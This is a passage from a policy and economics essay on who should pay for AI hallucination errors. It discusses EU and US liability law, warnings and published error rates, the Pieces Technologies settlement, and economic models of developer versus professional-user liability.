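Even for covered losses, the provider pays for a harmful error only if the product was defective, meaning it lacked the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

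No one can expect an assistant to be right every time, so a court has to decide how many errors are too many. In *EU liability rules in the age of Artificial Intelligence*, Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2021) suggested that courts may have to judge autonomous systems by their overall failure rate instead of the individual error. Google and Vodafone supported the project behind their report.

A failure-rate test would work much like negligence. In the example, 2.2% of answers are wrong and uncaught with the probe, and 1.6% with five samples. If a court decided that people were entitled to expect a rate of 2% or less, a provider using the probe would pay for all the covered harm and one using five samples would pay for none. The careful provider's price would fall back to 7 cents, and the effect on the activity level would disappear. To pick the right percentage, the court would also need much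 the same evidence about checks as the Hand test requires.

If courts instead treated each seriously wrong answer as a defect, the directive would come close to true strict liability. They may do so sooner for some products than for others. The directive requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to prevent it, which could matter to a company that sells a runtime check as a safety product. Warnings could make courts less likely to find a defect, because labels and instructions affect what people are entitled to expect.

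#### Proof and defenses

The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. The directive makes this easier through disclosure and presumptions. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A court presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
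- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

Once the victim proves a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

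These rules give providers only a partial reason to keep the logs of their runtime checks. A company that holds logs and refuses to produce them faces a presumption against it. But the duty to produce evidence covers only what is at the company's disposal, so the consequence for a company that never recorded anything is less clear.

The defense that matters most for software concerns timing. A toaster maker can escape liability by showing that the fault probably arose after the toaster left its control. A software maker can't use this defense while it still controls the software, even if the fault came from a bad update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Most providers run their models on their own servers and update them constantly, so they will rarely be able to use it. A victim might even argue that a missing runtime check was a missing safety update.

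Companies can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Researchers have documented hallucinations so thoroughly that this defence will seldom excuse them as a class, though it might excuse a new kind of failure. A court can also reduce compensation if the victim was partly at fault, for instance by ignoring a clear flag on an answer, but a third party's fault does not reduce what the company owes the victim.

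#### National laws shortly before the deadline

A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late. In late summer 2026, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, counted finished laws in three countries (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), drafts in twelve and first steps in seven. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. On 4 December, Austria's government had still not submitted a bill to parliament.

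The delay matters because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a country misses the deadline, victims have to rely on its existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

National laws will also differ somewhat, although the directive generally forbids stricter or looser national rules. Reed Smith noted that Finland will not let companies argue in their defence that a defect was undiscoverable, an exclusion the directive permits. Finland and Sweden have also drafted rules that ease the burden of proof at a lower threshold than the directive's "excessive difficulties", and it is doubtful whether the directive allows this.

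The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for the return of these rules, while the center-right opposed more regulation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### Strict liability for the most powerful models

In the 2024 essay *Your AI Breaks It?*, the legal scholar Weil wants American courts to go further than Europe for frontier models, the most capable ones. American law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which are uncommon and can put others at great risk even when done carefully. Weil thinks building powerful systems nobody fully understands belongs in the same category as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger.

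Weil's main argument is that courts applying negligence examine how carefully someone acted, but usually not the choice to do something risky in the first place (the "activity level"). After a car accident, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large vehicle. Similarly, a court would ask whether an AI developer ran the standard safety tests, but probably not whether it should have released the model at all. Weil believes those tests may be inadequate because AI safety is an unsolved problem. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its model caused might wait until better safeguards existed.

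Weil argues that this wouldn't stifle innovation, because developers and their customers will carry on if the benefits exceed the expected liability. This argument doesn't address Ramakrishnan's worry about benefits that nobody pays for, and Weil acknowledges that developers would still invest too little in safety research that helps everyone.

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If N such near misses occur for each catastrophe, and K is the most that a company and its insurers can pay, the extra damages can cover catastrophic harm of up to N × K. If K is $10 billion, the damages could cover a harm of $10 trillion with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, but only $100 billion with ten. Weil concedes that the method fails if near misses are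 rare. It also requires courts to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that didn't happen.

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) gives some theoretical support for damages above the actual harm. It models products such as self-driving cars, which can cause ordinary accidents and also carry an extreme risk of social harm too large for companies to be held fully liable. Raising liability for ordinary accidents above the actual loss can stop companies from giving AI too much autonomy, and can make society better off even if companies do less research as a result.

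Suppose each answer in the example also adds a one-in-ten-billion chance of a $1 billion disaster that the provider could never pay for. That adds 10 cents of expected harm, so an answer costs society 33 cents while the provider charges 23. Raising damages for ordinary errors from $10 to $16.25 would bring the price to 33 cents. The drawback is that the provider would then spend up to $16.25 to prevent an error that does $10 of ordinary harm. Chen and Hua found that a well-designed rule could still produce the right amount of autonomy and balanced research into general risks, but could not achieve full efficiency when research targeted the extreme risk specifically.

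Neither argument applies to most everyday hallucinations. An assistant that misquotes a fare is not dangerous in the way dynamite is, and few of its errors come close to causing anything worse. A court that accepted Weil's view of frontier models could still apply ordinary negligence to a legal research tool that lacked an error check.

### American proposals in late 2026

The Trump administration prefers liability, mainly under existing law, to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued that existing liability laws would work better than new regulation. On October 9 a new federal task force told developers to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and remedy any harm. Legal experts told Eastland there were few precedents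 on who pays when an AI agent does damage, or on how careful developers have to be.

Existing law mostly applies a negligence standard to runtime checks, and American product liability has also moved toward negligence. Ball dates the change for design defects to 1998, when the American Law Institute, whose guidance many judges follow, recommended weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. He adds that software companies routinely disclaim liability in their user agreements.

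The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, has written a model bill for American states that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute's summary of its reasons points out that only a few companies have access to the evidence of carelessness, and that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses (Future of Life Institute, 2026). A companion bill would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers (Future of Life Institute, 2026). This second bill is more relevant to runtime error checks, since a single wrong answer is rarely a catastrophe, but it would leave victims relying on existing American law on design defects.

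Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in October. It would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Neither is law, and both concern third parties. They could help a stranger whose files an agent deletes, but would do less for a customer whom a chatbot misleads about a fare, because that customer is the user, not a third party.

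## Disclosure: warning users and publishing error rates

Disclosure rules rely on informed customers rather than lawsuits to give providers a reason to run checks. They use general warnings that AI can make mistakes, published error rates, and legal protection for providers that disclose.

### When informed buyers are enough

For the assistant whose errors do $10 of harm on average, an unchecked answer leaves the user with an expected loss of 40 cents, and checking it with five samples reduces that to 16 cents. A user who knows both figures will pay up to 24 cents more per answer for the checked service. The check costs the provider 6 cents per answer, including false alarms, so running it is profitable. Five samples also beat the probe by about a cent, as under strict liability.

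Daughety and Reinganum (2010), in *Economic Analysis of Products Liability*, survey the general theory. For each unit sold, let c(x) be the production cost when the firm takes care x, u(x) the expected loss that the buyer bears, and v(x) the firm's expected liability cost. An informed buyer deducts u(x) from the price she is willing to pay, so the firm effectively bears all three costs:

u(x) + v(x) + c(x)

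Without liability, v(x) is zero and u(x) is the entire expected harm. The firm then chooses the level of care that is best for society, even if it is a monopolist. Liability would only add legal costs, so the best rule in this idealized market is no liability.

If buyers can't observe care, the price depends on the care they expect, so extra care adds to the firm's costs without raising the price. The firm therefore takes as little care as possible, and buyers correctly expect this. The conclusion then reverses, and strict liability works better unless litigation is extremely expensive.

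A firm with a low error rate could solve the problem by publishing it. In the simplest models, the safest firm discloses first because it can then charge more. The next safest follows so that buyers don't group it with the worse firms, and so on. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked perfectly, the law wouldn't need to require disclosure, but unraveling depends on several conditions that AI services often don't meet.

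Buyers need error rates they can compare. If each company tests its own model on its own questions, one may report 2% and another 4% only because the questions differ. Without a shared test, withholding an error rate also stops looking suspicious, because even an excellent provider can say that no accepted test exists.

Buyers must also consider the error rate when they choose a service. Those who look only at price will pick the unchecked assistant because it is cheaper.

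For disclosure to work, the harm must also fall on the buyer. If half of the $10 harm per error falls on strangers, an informed buyer counts only $5. That justifies paying for the probe but not for the upgrade to five samples, which is worth buying only if the buyer's harm is at least $8.17 per error. If all the harm falls on strangers, as with the Munich publishers, buyers have no reason to pay for any check.

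### Warnings on every answer

A general warning costs a provider almost nothing, but users can't tell from it which answers are wrong, so anyone who takes it seriously has to check every answer.

Suppose verifying an answer takes $1 worth of a user's time and always reveals any error. The table compares a service that gives a general warning with one that shows users the flags from the five-sample check instead of withholding the flagged answers. As before, 400 of 10,000 answers are wrong.

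| What the user sees | Answers verified | Errors found | User's time per error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general warning | 10,000 | 400 | $25 |
| Flags on doubtful answers | 1,200 | 240 | $5 |

When an average error costs $10, users should ignore the general warning and check only the flagged answers. Including the $500 cost of the samples raises the cost of finding each error from $5 to about $7, which is still less than the error would cost. If an average error costs $39, checking every answer is worthwhile, but checking only the flagged ones still leaves the user and provider together about $2,000 better off per 10,000 answers.

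Experiments give mixed evidence on how people respond to warnings. In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar and colleagues showed 419 people questions with answers that were accurate, slightly hallucinated or badly hallucinated, and warned some of them about possible inaccuracies. The warning helped people recognize hallucinations and did not significantly reduce their trust in accurate answers. However, the participants' task was to rate accuracy, so they were already looking for errors. Users who see the same warning repeatedly while working may react differently.

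*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) used a task closer to everyday use. Its 400 participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in pictures. They answered alone, saw a language model's advice, and then answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, some saw it with the uncertain parts highlighted, and some saw a version that left the final answer implicit. These changes made people less likely to follow bad advice, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. In some conditions, people also became more confident after wrongly accepting or rejecting advice.

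Warnings give users little of the protection that a runtime check does, but a provider may rely on a warning instead. Warnings helped OpenAI defeat a defamation claim in *Walters v. OpenAI*, and under the European directive they affect how much safety people are entitled to expect. If a warning lowers the damages a provider expects to pay, the provider takes less of the harm from errors into account when deciding whether to buy a check.

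### Confidence labels

A label that varies from answer to answer is more useful than a fixed one. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed doubt in the first person, as in the paper's title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

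*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) found that people tended to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people were better at judging whether the answers were correct.

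To produce such a label, a provider has to estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong, which is what a runtime check does. The label therefore has the same weaknesses as the check. For example, an invented case name that appears in every sample will get a high-confidence label. This could be worse than no label, because the user may skip a search that would have exposed the error.

Showing the score saves some correct answers that a provider would otherwise withhold, because users can read a doubtful answer and decide whether to check it. This works best where checking is easy, as when a lawyer can look up a citation in a minute. A patient can do much less to check a diagnosis.

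### Restaurant grades and water reports

There is no good evidence yet on whether publishing AI error rates makes providers check more, because the practice is too new. Other industries have published quality measures for decades. The best-known example is the restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County.

In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a grade from their latest health inspection. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie reported that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to hygiene. Revenue increased by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and fell by 1% at those with a C. They also compared hospital admissions in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California from 1995 to 1999, and concluded that the grades had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20%.

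Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the health result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California shortly before the grades appeared, so illness would have fallen afterward anyway. The same analysis showed the same apparent effect in other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading.

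The 20% figure is therefore not reliable evidence that grades prevent illness. Restaurants may still have responded to the grades, but higher scores could partly reflect more generous inspectors. Ho had already found in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012) that almost every restaurant in San Diego received an A, which made the grade nearly useless for choosing where to eat. An AI benchmark on which every model scores 98% would be just as little help in choosing a model.

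The evidence from drinking water is more encouraging. Amendments to the Safe Drinking Water Act in 1996 required American water suppliers to give customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. Suppliers serving more than 10,000 people had to mail it, while smaller ones could use other methods, such as a newspaper notice. In *The impacts of the "right to know"* (2008), Bennear and Olmstead studied 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. They estimated that the policy reduced total violations by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%, among suppliers that had to mail the report.

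Households usually can't switch water suppliers, so lost sales are an unlikely explanation. Complaints, local politics and managers' embarrassment are more plausible. These pressures could also affect an AI provider whose customers can't easily switch, though a private software company doesn't answer to local voters as many water suppliers do.

The water reports also had two advantages over the documents that AI developers publish. Customers received them by mail, and they listed violations of legal limits that applied to every supplier, whereas no comparable limit exists for hallucinations.

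Even so, some suppliers improved their numbers without improving their water. Under the rule for coliform bacteria, a large supplier was in violation if more than 5% of its samples in a month tested positive. Three positive samples out of 40 (7.5%) broke the rule, but three out of 60 (5%) did not. Bennear, Jessoe and Olmstead reported in *Sampling Out* (2009) that Massachusetts suppliers strategically took extra samples and avoided a significant number of violations. An AI provider could similarly add easy questions to its test. If its system gets 400 of 10,000 questions wrong, adding another 10,000 that the system always gets right will halve the error rate from 4% to 2%.

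### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

A 2024 dispute in Texas centered on the choice of measure. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold an AI system that summarized patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it. The company was already promoting a low "severe hallucination rate" when it announced its millionth summary. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it later advertised a severe rate of less than 1 per 100,000 and a "critical" rate of less than 0.001%, which are the same number.

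The Texas Attorney General's Office announced in September 2024 that the state's investigation had found these figures "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals. The announcement quoted the rate per 100,000 without specifying the unit, which greatly affects the number of errors implied. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. At one severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries, about 54 summaries would contain one. If the rate applied to sentences and each summary had 20, there would be about 1,080 severe hallucinations.

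A hospital could hardly test the claim on its own. To be 95% confident that severe hallucinations occurred in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries, its staff would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find none. At three minutes each, that would take 15,000 hours. The result would also depend on the company's definition of "severe."

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its rate. It told The HIPAA Journal that the industry had no common way to classify hallucinations in hospital summaries by risk, so it had developed its own (*Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*). Its competitors have done so too. Abridge, which also drafts clinical notes, uses one scale for how well the transcript supports a claim and a three-level scale for how much harm an unsupported claim could do. Abridge's "major" errors may not be the same as Pieces' "severe" ones,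 so a hospital can't simply compare the two companies' rates.

The settlement required Pieces to explain its products better, but not to improve them. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) describes the terms. For five years, Pieces must either define any accuracy measure it advertises and explain its calculation, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. Pieces must also tell customers about its products' known or reasonably knowable limitations, including risks to patients, and about misuses that make errors more likely.

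The agreement imposed no fine, although Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, 2024). It also set no maximum error rate and did not require Pieces to run any check. Pieces must explain a measure only if it advertises one, so it could avoid this requirement by removing the number from its brochures. It would still have to disclose limitations, but hospitals would have even less basis for comparing products.

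An independent audit would make a published error rate more credible, but a standard test would do more to help buyers compare products. If two companies define their error rates differently, buyers can't tell from those rates which product is safer, even if both rates have been honestly audited.

### Whether mandatory reporting discourages measurement

A law could go further than the Texas settlement and make every provider publish any error rates it has measured. But if measuring is optional, such a law could lead providers to measure less. Daughety and Reinganum cite theoretical work by Matthews and Postlewaite and by Shavell in which a duty to disclose discourages firms from finding out how good their products are.

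In one example, a provider's error rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%, and each error costs the buyer $10. If buyers know the rate is 2%, they will pay 20 cents less per answer than for a perfect service, and if they know it is 6%, they will pay 60 cents less. If nobody knows the rate, buyers deduct the average, 40 cents.

If the provider measures its error rate and must publish the result, the average deduction is still 40 cents, so it can't recover the cost of the test through a higher average price. If publishing is voluntary and buyers assume that a provider that publishes nothing hasn't measured, it can publish a 2% error rate but hide a 6% one. That lowers the average deduction to 30 cents, which makes the test worth up to 10 cents per answer to the provider.

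Voluntary disclosure encourages providers to measure their error rates but lets them withhold bad results. If buyers knew that testing was cheap and common, they would become suspicious of providers that published nothing, which would restore some pressure to publish. Mandatory publication wouldn't stop all testing, because providers also measure for other reasons, such as choosing the right check. But it would add to the legal reasons that negligence law already gives them not to measure.

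Water law avoids most of this problem by requiring suppliers to take samples as well as report the results. An AI rule could similarly specify the test, the kinds of questions and how often providers must run it. The questions would have to change regularly, or developers would train their models to do well on them. The Texas settlement takes a weaker approach. It covers limitations that are "reasonably knowable", so Pieces can't always excuse a missing warning by saying it never investigated.

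### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

A provider may disclose more willingly if it gets something in return. The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill, would protect AI developers from civil liability for errors when a licensed professional uses their product in work for a client. It counts a company that sells someone else's model under its own brand as a developer, so it would cover many deployers, but not when a chatbot gives a consumer the wrong fare.

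To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card and the model specification before releasing the product, and keep both current. The model card describes the training data, test methods, performance, limitations and safeguards against errors. The model specification is the set of instructions that shape the model's behavior. The developer could remove trade secrets unrelated to safety if it gave a written reason. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and failure modes.

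The bill sets no minimum accuracy. A developer without a runtime check could still qualify for the bill's liability protection if it described its safeguards honestly and as rigorously as its peers do. It would lose that protection for reckless or willful misconduct, and fraud claims would remain possible.

The loss would move to the professional and the client. Haykel (2025), a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, concludes in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that the professional would bear final legal responsibility. Senator Cynthia Lummis's office likewise emphasized that professionals would keep their duty to verify AI output, in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025). A client whose lawyer failed to look up a citation could still sue for malpractice. But if a careful lawyer missed an error that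 no reasonable review would have caught, the client would probably bear the loss.

In the legal research example, immunity would remove the provider's legal reason to upgrade from the probe to five samples. The provider would keep the probe unless law firms paid for the better check, which would be well worth its price to them. The case for the bill is strongest for professional users like these, because they bear more of the loss than casual users do and can better understand technical documents. But professionals can't tell which product is worth the higher price if each developer chooses its own performance measures.

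Haykel similarly objects that AI companies' disclosure practices vary and change quickly, so professionals might receive incomplete or outdated information while developers enjoyed full protection. Because participation is voluntary, a developer with a riskier product might also stay out. That developer could still face ordinary lawsuits, but Haykel doubts that these are an adequate deterrent. He suggests narrower protection, such as a cap on damages, or immunity only from lawsuits by customers who have a contract with the developer, so that other people could still sue.

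The bill also gives developers a mixed incentive to look for problems. A developer would have 30 days to update its documents after discovering a significant new failure mode, and it would lose immunity if a late update caused harm. According to Daughety and Reinganum's survey, a firm without liability has no reason to warn existing customers about a danger it finds after the sale, so the deadline would give it one. However, the 30 days begin only when the developer discovers the failure, so a developer that tests less will face fewer deadlines. It would still have to publish evaluations as rigorous as those of its peers, and it could lose protection if its ignorance amounted to recklessness.

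California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would offer AI developers legal protection in return for audits instead of documents. Private organizations would certify developers that reduced serious risks, and certified developers would have a defense in suits over injury or property damage. Haykel warns that the certifiers would depend on developers for income and might compete for their business by being lenient.

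The RISE Act has made little progress. Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it on June 12, 2025, to take effect on December 1 that year. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* lists no cosponsors, and in July 2026 PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* still showed the bill in the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill will expire unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027. Another member would then have to reintroduce it, because Lummis is leaving the Senate after one term, according to Roll Call's *Wyoming Sen. Cynthia Lummis will not run for reelection in 2026* (2025).

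## Developer, deployer or professional user: who should do the checking

The RISE Act would leave a professional responsible for errors that the developer of her AI tool could also have prevented. Making a lawyer pay for errors gives her good reason to check the tool's answers, but a developer that never pays has less reason to make them accurate. Economists who have begun to model this trade-off disagree about who should be liable, and their models rest on assumptions about behavior, not on data from actual claims.

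### An expert who can't see how accurate her AI is

De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model an expert who must choose between a safe and a risky option. A lawyer, for example, can settle a case or take it to trial. The safe option brings her nothing and harms nobody. The risky one is worth V to her, but with probability q it causes a larger harm, H, to a client or someone else. Before choosing, she can buy a recommendation from an AI system.

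The AI's accuracy is the probability that it isn't hallucinating. When it hallucinates, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss, so an AI with an accuracy of 0.60 still gives the right recommendation 80% of the time. Everyone knows the baseline accuracy of current technology. The developer can pay to improve on it, but the expert can't see whether the developer has done so. She can check a recommendation at a cost of k, and her check exposes a share m of hallucinations. Unlike a runtime check, it never raises a false alarm.

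If the expert is liable, she is responsible for all the harm her choice may cause, so she checks exactly when checking is worth its cost. But the developer invests nothing in improving accuracy, because the expert can't see an improvement and so pays only for baseline accuracy. She knows that if she paid more, the developer could take the money and skip the work.

A developer that is liable when the expert follows its AI's recommendation can reduce the damages it pays by making the AI more accurate. Harm occurs only if the risky option is harmful (probability q), the AI is hallucinating (1 − accuracy) and the coin toss lands on the risky option (½), so the developer's expected damages are q × (1 − accuracy) × H/2. It invests until the marginal cost of accuracy equals **qH/2**. If the expert also checks, only a share 1 − m of hallucinations get past her, and the developer stops investing when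 the marginal cost reaches **(1 − m)qH/2**.

Suppose q = 0.4, H = $100 and m = 0.5, and the marginal cost of accuracy is $100 times the gain so far. Without a check by the expert, qH/2 is $20, so the developer raises accuracy by 0.20. With a check, the figure is $10, so the gain is 0.10. The table starts from a baseline accuracy of 0.60.

| Who is liable, and whether the expert checks | Accuracy | Expected harm per decision |
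|---|---|---|
| Expert liable, and she checks | 0.60 | $4 |
| Developer liable, and she doesn't check | 0.80 | $4 |
| Developer liable, and she checks | 0.70 | **$3** |

Harm is lowest when the developer and the expert using the AI both work to reduce errors, even though the AI is then less accurate than it would be if the expert did no checking. Getting both to contribute is difficult because an expert who neither pays for the harm nor worries about her reputation gains nothing by checking.

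### Why the best rule may change as models improve

To compare the rules, suppose also that the risky option is worth $20 to the expert, a check costs her $1, and her reputation is not at stake. If she is liable, she ignores the AI when its accuracy is below 0.33, checks its recommendations when its accuracy is between 0.33 and 0.88, and trusts it without checking when its accuracy is higher. The next table shows the net benefit per decision, which is the value of the risky options she takes minus the harm, the cost of checking and the developer's investment.

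| Baseline accuracy | Expert liable | Developer liable | Developer liable only if the expert checked | Expert liable and able to see accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | $0.42 | $0.10 | **$1.61** | $1.84 |
| 0.60 | $4.64 | $5.60 | **$5.83** | $6.07 |
| 0.75 | $7.18 | **$8.90** | $8.37 | $8.92 |

The best results are in the last column. If the expert could see accuracy, the developer could charge her for every improvement, and making her liable would give both of them the right incentives. Publishing comparable error rates would therefore strengthen the case for holding professionals liable. The other columns show what the law can achieve without published error rates, with the best of the three rules in bold.

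Of the first two rules, expert liability is better at a baseline of 0.35 and developer liability above about 0.41. De Chiara and colleagues prove more generally (Proposition 2) that expert liability can be better only where a liable expert would check, and that developer liability is always better above some baseline. As the AI improves, the expert's check finds fewer hallucinations and adds less, while only a liable developer keeps improving the AI.

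Developer liability does well even though it makes the expert careless, because the developer can foresee her carelessness. If the damages from selling to her would exceed what she would pay, the developer can set a price she won't accept.

The best rule may therefore change over time. It could also differ between tasks, since the same model may be dependable on contract summaries and unreliable on case citations. A law that named one responsible party for all professional uses would not account for these differences.

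For low-risk decisions, developer liability is always the better rule. If q is at most 0.2 in the example, the expert would choose the risky option even without the AI. She makes the same choices and does the same checking no matter who is liable, so the only effect of developer liability is to improve accuracy.

An expert may care about a bad outcome even if the developer pays for it, because it can damage her reputation. Proposition 1 covers experts whose expected loss of reputation is greater than V. Developer liability can still make such an expert check too little and take too many risks, but it can also have the opposite effects. Suppose a harmful outcome costs her $60 in reputation and the AI's accuracy is 0.30. She wouldn't use so poor an AI if she were liable, but when the developer pays for the harm, she uses it and wastes effort checking it. In other cases, developer liability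 makes her avoid an AI that she would have used, checked and sometimes taken a risk on if she were liable. She avoids it because she knows she won't bother to check it and may damage her reputation.

Under developer liability, a better human check can lead to a worse AI (Proposition 3). If the expert's detection rate rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the developer would raise the AI's accuracy by 0.04 instead of 0.10 when she checks. This may be sensible, because her check now catches more errors. It is inefficient if the developer and the expert would together have been better off with a more accurate AI that needed no checking, which the developer ignores because it counts only its own costs.

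Greater concern for reputation can also reduce the AI's accuracy, because the expert demands a more accurate AI before she will act on it, and a developer that can't profitably reach that level invests nothing. Higher baseline accuracy can lower joint profits if it makes the AI just accurate enough that the expert stops checking. The developer then has to pay for the extra accuracy that replaces her check.

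### Shifting liability only if the expert checked

A third rule makes the expert liable unless she checked the AI's recommendation, in which case the developer is liable. This gives her a reason to check and still gives the developer a reason to invest. In the example, it is the best of the three rules at baselines of 0.35 and 0.60.

At 0.75, this rule does worse than plain developer liability because it makes the expert check too much. Checking stops being worthwhile once accuracy reaches 0.88, but she continues until it reaches 0.96, partly to pass the liability on to the developer. Above 0.96 she stops checking, so the developer owes nothing and has no reason to improve accuracy further.

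The rule also requires a good deal of evidence, because a court must be able to establish that the expert checked, and sometimes what she found. Otherwise an expert with little reputation at stake could discover a hallucination, keep quiet and take the risky option at the developer's expense.

With the conditional rule available, the case for simple expert liability becomes narrow. Proposition 4 assumes that a court can verify that the expert checked. Expert liability can then be the best rule only if all of these conditions hold:

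- Checking is worth its cost.
- Baseline accuracy is in the range where a liable expert would check.
- The expert has little reputation at stake.
- A court can't verify what her check found.

De Chiara and colleagues caution that these conditions may not be rare, because proof of a human check is hard to obtain and expensive to argue over. A lawyer can say she read every case, but usually only she knows how carefully. An automated check could log the test and its result, so the conditional rule is more practical for software than for people.

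Splitting the damages can weaken both parties' incentives. With an even split and a baseline of 0.60, the expert in the example would stop checking and the developer would raise accuracy by only 0.10. The net benefit would be $4.90, compared with $5.60 if the developer paid all the damages.

### Users who trust the AI too much

The expert in that model can't see how accurate the AI is, but she predicts it correctly. Real users often misjudge it, and experiments have found that people tend to overestimate how accurate an AI model's answers are. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) examines how this affects liability.

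In their model, the AI and the user supply different information. For example, a doctor's AI might predict whether a patient has cancer, while the doctor works out whether that patient would benefit from treatment. Her effort can prevent harm by showing that a risky treatment isn't worthwhile. The user notices when the AI's accuracy changes, so the developer can charge for improvements. If the user also judges the accuracy correctly, making her fully liable is best, because she then puts in the right amount of effort and the price she is willing to pay gives the developer the right incentive to improve accuracy.

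A professional user who overestimates an AI's accuracy puts too little effort into checking its predictions. The developer may invest too little or too much in accuracy, depending on how the user's perception of it changes as the AI improves. If each wrong prediction costs her $100, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% is worth $10 per prediction to her. If she thinks accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%, she will pay only $5 more, and the developer will underinvest. If she thinks it has risen from 82% to 97%, she will pay $15 more, and the developer will overinvest.

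Moving some liability from the user to the developer can help, but the effect depends on whether the developer was investing too much or too little in accuracy. A developer that was investing too much will cut back, and the user may take more care because the AI is less accurate, although her smaller share of the liability gives her less reason to. A developer that was investing too little now has more reason to improve the AI, but it also knows that users take less care as the AI gets better and that it will pay for part of the harm this causes. It may therefore invest even less.

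Overconfidence can do more damage when the AI is very reliable. If an AI is right 98% of the time and its user believes it is right 99.5% of the time, she underestimates its error rate by three-quarters when deciding how careful to be. If the AI were right 80% of the time, the same 1.5-point mistake would make her underestimate its error rate by only 7.5%. This weakens the argument that people can safely stop checking once models are good enough, because they may stop too early.

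Obidzinski and Oytana have changed their view of negligence. An earlier version of their paper, *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (2022), found only underinvestment and concluded that a negligence rule with a minimum level of accuracy would generally produce the best outcome. The 2025 version allows for overinvestment, which a minimum can't prevent, and gives more weight to the difficulty of choosing the minimum.

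Education could correct users' beliefs. A monopolist has no reason to tell its customers that its product is less accurate than they think, but a competitor might.

### Asking people to supervise a reliable system

Research on inspection has found that even users who know the error rate may miss rare errors. Users can also end up taking the blame when a system fails. After a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car, prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. An article in JOLT Digest, an online publication of the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, calls the driver a "liability sponge" who absorbed the blame for failures in the system's design.

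De Chiara and colleagues treat the expert's detection rate as fixed. If that rate falls as the AI improves, a rule that relies on the expert's check will prevent less harm than their model implies. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules* (2024), Obidzinski and Oytana model this effect in systems such as partly automated cars. The more situations the AI handles alone, the less attentive its user is when she has to step in. Holding the manufacturer liable gives it more reason to improve the AI, but can also raise the price and leave some people without the AI.

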